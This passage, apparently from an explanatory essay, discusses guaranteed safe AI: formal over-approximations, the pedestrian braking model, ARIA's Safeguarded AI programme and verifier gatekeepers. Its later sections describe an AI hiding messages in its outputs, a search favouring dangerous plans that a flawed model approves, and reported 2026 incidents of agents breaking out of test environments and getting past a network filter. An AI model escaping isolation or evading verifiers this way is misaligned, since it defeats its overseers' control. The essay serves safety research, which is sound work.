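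Ammann proposes the guarantee in the third row. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and reject the virus if any pair could let it enter a cell. This wouldn't require simulating a body. Because the check is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

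The proposal makes the problem much smaller, but its soundness depends on biology. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that modelled only the proteins themselves could approve an influenza virus. Biologists know about those sugars and could add them to the model, but they would still need evidence that the model leaves out no other way into the cell. Ammann herself says that the full scheme, which also includes a store of antibodies against each potential threat, is too hard for current methods.

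Proofs about a specific machine raise Fetzer's question again. A buyer who receives a synthesiser with a certificate has to know that the certificate applies to that machine and that the machine has no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Dickson believes this would require continual physical inspections. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to one device. The buyer would then have to trust whoever designed and made the protected hardware, instead of the machine's owner.

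### The price of over-approximation

A model that allows every imaginable event is sound, but no action is provably safe under it. The question is whether a model can allow enough events to be sound and still let the system do its job.

Suppose a vehicle passes a pedestrian who is standing 1.5 metres from its path. The model lets the pedestrian step towards the path at any moment, at any speed up to u. The vehicle begins to brake 0.1 seconds later, at 6 m/s². If it is too close to stop, its front must get past before the pedestrian reaches its path. A vehicle at speed v needs 0.1 v + v²/12 metres to stop, and at constant speed it covers that distance in 0.1 + v/12 seconds. The pedestrian needs 1.5/u seconds, so the highest provably safe speed is

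v = 12 × (1.5/u − 0.1)

| What the model allows the pedestrian to do | Highest provably safe speed |
|---|---|
| Stand still | No limit |
| Walk at up to 1.5 m/s | 10.8 m/s |
| Hurry at up to 2.5 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Run at up to 5 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| Move at up to 15 m/s, faster than any human | 0 |

Uber's software in Tempe used the top row for pedestrians it had classified as "other". The bottom row is sound for every pedestrian, but under it the vehicle cannot pass anyone. The engineers have to choose a row in between, where the guarantee excludes some real people, such as a child who runs after a ball. A fence along the pavement would remove this limit for as long as it stands, which is why engineered environments need much less modelling.

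One reader of Ammann's essay called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The same reader thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. However, the guarantee is conditional, so a monitor can check the condition while the proof covers what follows from it. The objection to over-approximations is harder to answer in general, because their feasibility depends on the domain. Physical limits on speed and acceleration give a usable model of a pedestrian's movement over the next second. Another reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, so as to rule out that an AI system manipulates the people it talks to. There is no comparable physical limit on how a sentence can affect someone.

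Ammann largely accepts this boundary. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on the choices of individual people. She recommends it for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The second reader also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only tasks with formal guarantees. Ammann replies to such critics that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, which is plausible but doesn't yet give an estimate of that share.

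### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output against a world model and a specification.

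In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that AI has advanced faster than the programme expected and that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for building and checking formal models, and on making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop machine-learning capabilities, but that money now goes into the tools.

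The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA has also named microelectronics as a likely early field. In both, people have designed most of the environment and can write down how it should behave. Earlier work, including the seL4 kernel and a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that verification is possible there, but it took a great deal of expert labour. Ammann expects AI systems to do much of that labour and to produce proofs far larger than any so far.

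The revised plan still includes the wider goal of a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, continuous physical change, chance and neural networks. The intended uses include energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials. By May 2026, the work on tools was fully funded, while some of the money for applications was still available. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The move towards software narrows the practical disagreement. Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly favours using AI to write verified software, although he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks, in which case someone still has to deal with the risks of those systems. Verified software also wouldn't settle the harder question of whether anyone can build a trustworthy model of a city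 street or a human body.

Dickson and Ammann disagree about whether AI will help with the modelling. Dickson expects it to speed up only the proofs, which come after the modelling. Ammann describes assistants that suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, while human experts keep control of the result. Such an assistant could well have led the radar's designers to consider the moon, but it could not have measured the permeability of rock that nobody had drilled. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining doubt will concern the specifications and assumptions. The revised plan makes the same point and funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

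### Systems that change their own environment

Omohundro cites bridges as evidence that engineers can justify long-lasting confidence without a perfect model of the world. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge-building rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a structure that satisfies every rule and fails in a way the rules don't cover.

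An AI system can cause the same problem without any such wish. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous but wrongly approved by the world model. A system that proposes a plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing such a plan. If it instead searches ten million plans for the one with the highest predicted benefit, it will almost certainly find some of the dangerous ones, about ten on average. It may then prefer them, because a plan can look better than it is when the model leaves out its harms. The error rate on typical plans is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on plans that a strong search selects.

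Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create new situations, and write that engineers should assume conditions will shift. For models based on physics, they propose that the specification should forbid the system from leaving the conditions in which the theory is known to be accurate. A vehicle's specification could likewise forbid driving on ice. Such a rule works only if the model can predict which actions would lead outside the conditions in which it is accurate.

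Ammann restricts the claim to AI systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly, but that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She also proposes limiting what such a system can communicate. If the verifier accepts only a solution that is provably correct and provably the only one, the system can either give that answer or decline. This conveys at most one bit of information, and the system can't hide a message in its choice of wording or design. Where a task has many acceptable solutions, the verifier could instead limit how much information the choice among them carries.

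This protection assumes that the system can affect the world only through the verifier. Several incidents in 2026 showed how such an assumption can fail. OpenAI reported that AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had assumed was isolated. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

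Each test relied on an environment assumption, roughly that the agent could reach only machines that belonged to the test. In the misconfigured tests, this was false before the agents did anything, so checking the network could have revealed it. With the filter, the assumption held only as long as no agent found a way around it. Engineers can't rule out such a workaround by watching less capable agents or agents that never try to find one.

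The incidents don't test guaranteed safe AI, which would place a verifier between the agent and the network. But the verifier would depend on the same assumption of isolation, since it can't check what doesn't pass through it. Omohundro proposes proving the isolation too, starting with the hardware that AI systems run on. This is a much smaller task than modelling the open world, because people designed every part of a computer network. The proof would still have to cover the physical behaviour of the chips, or an agent could use an effect like the flipping memory bits to escape a provably closed network.
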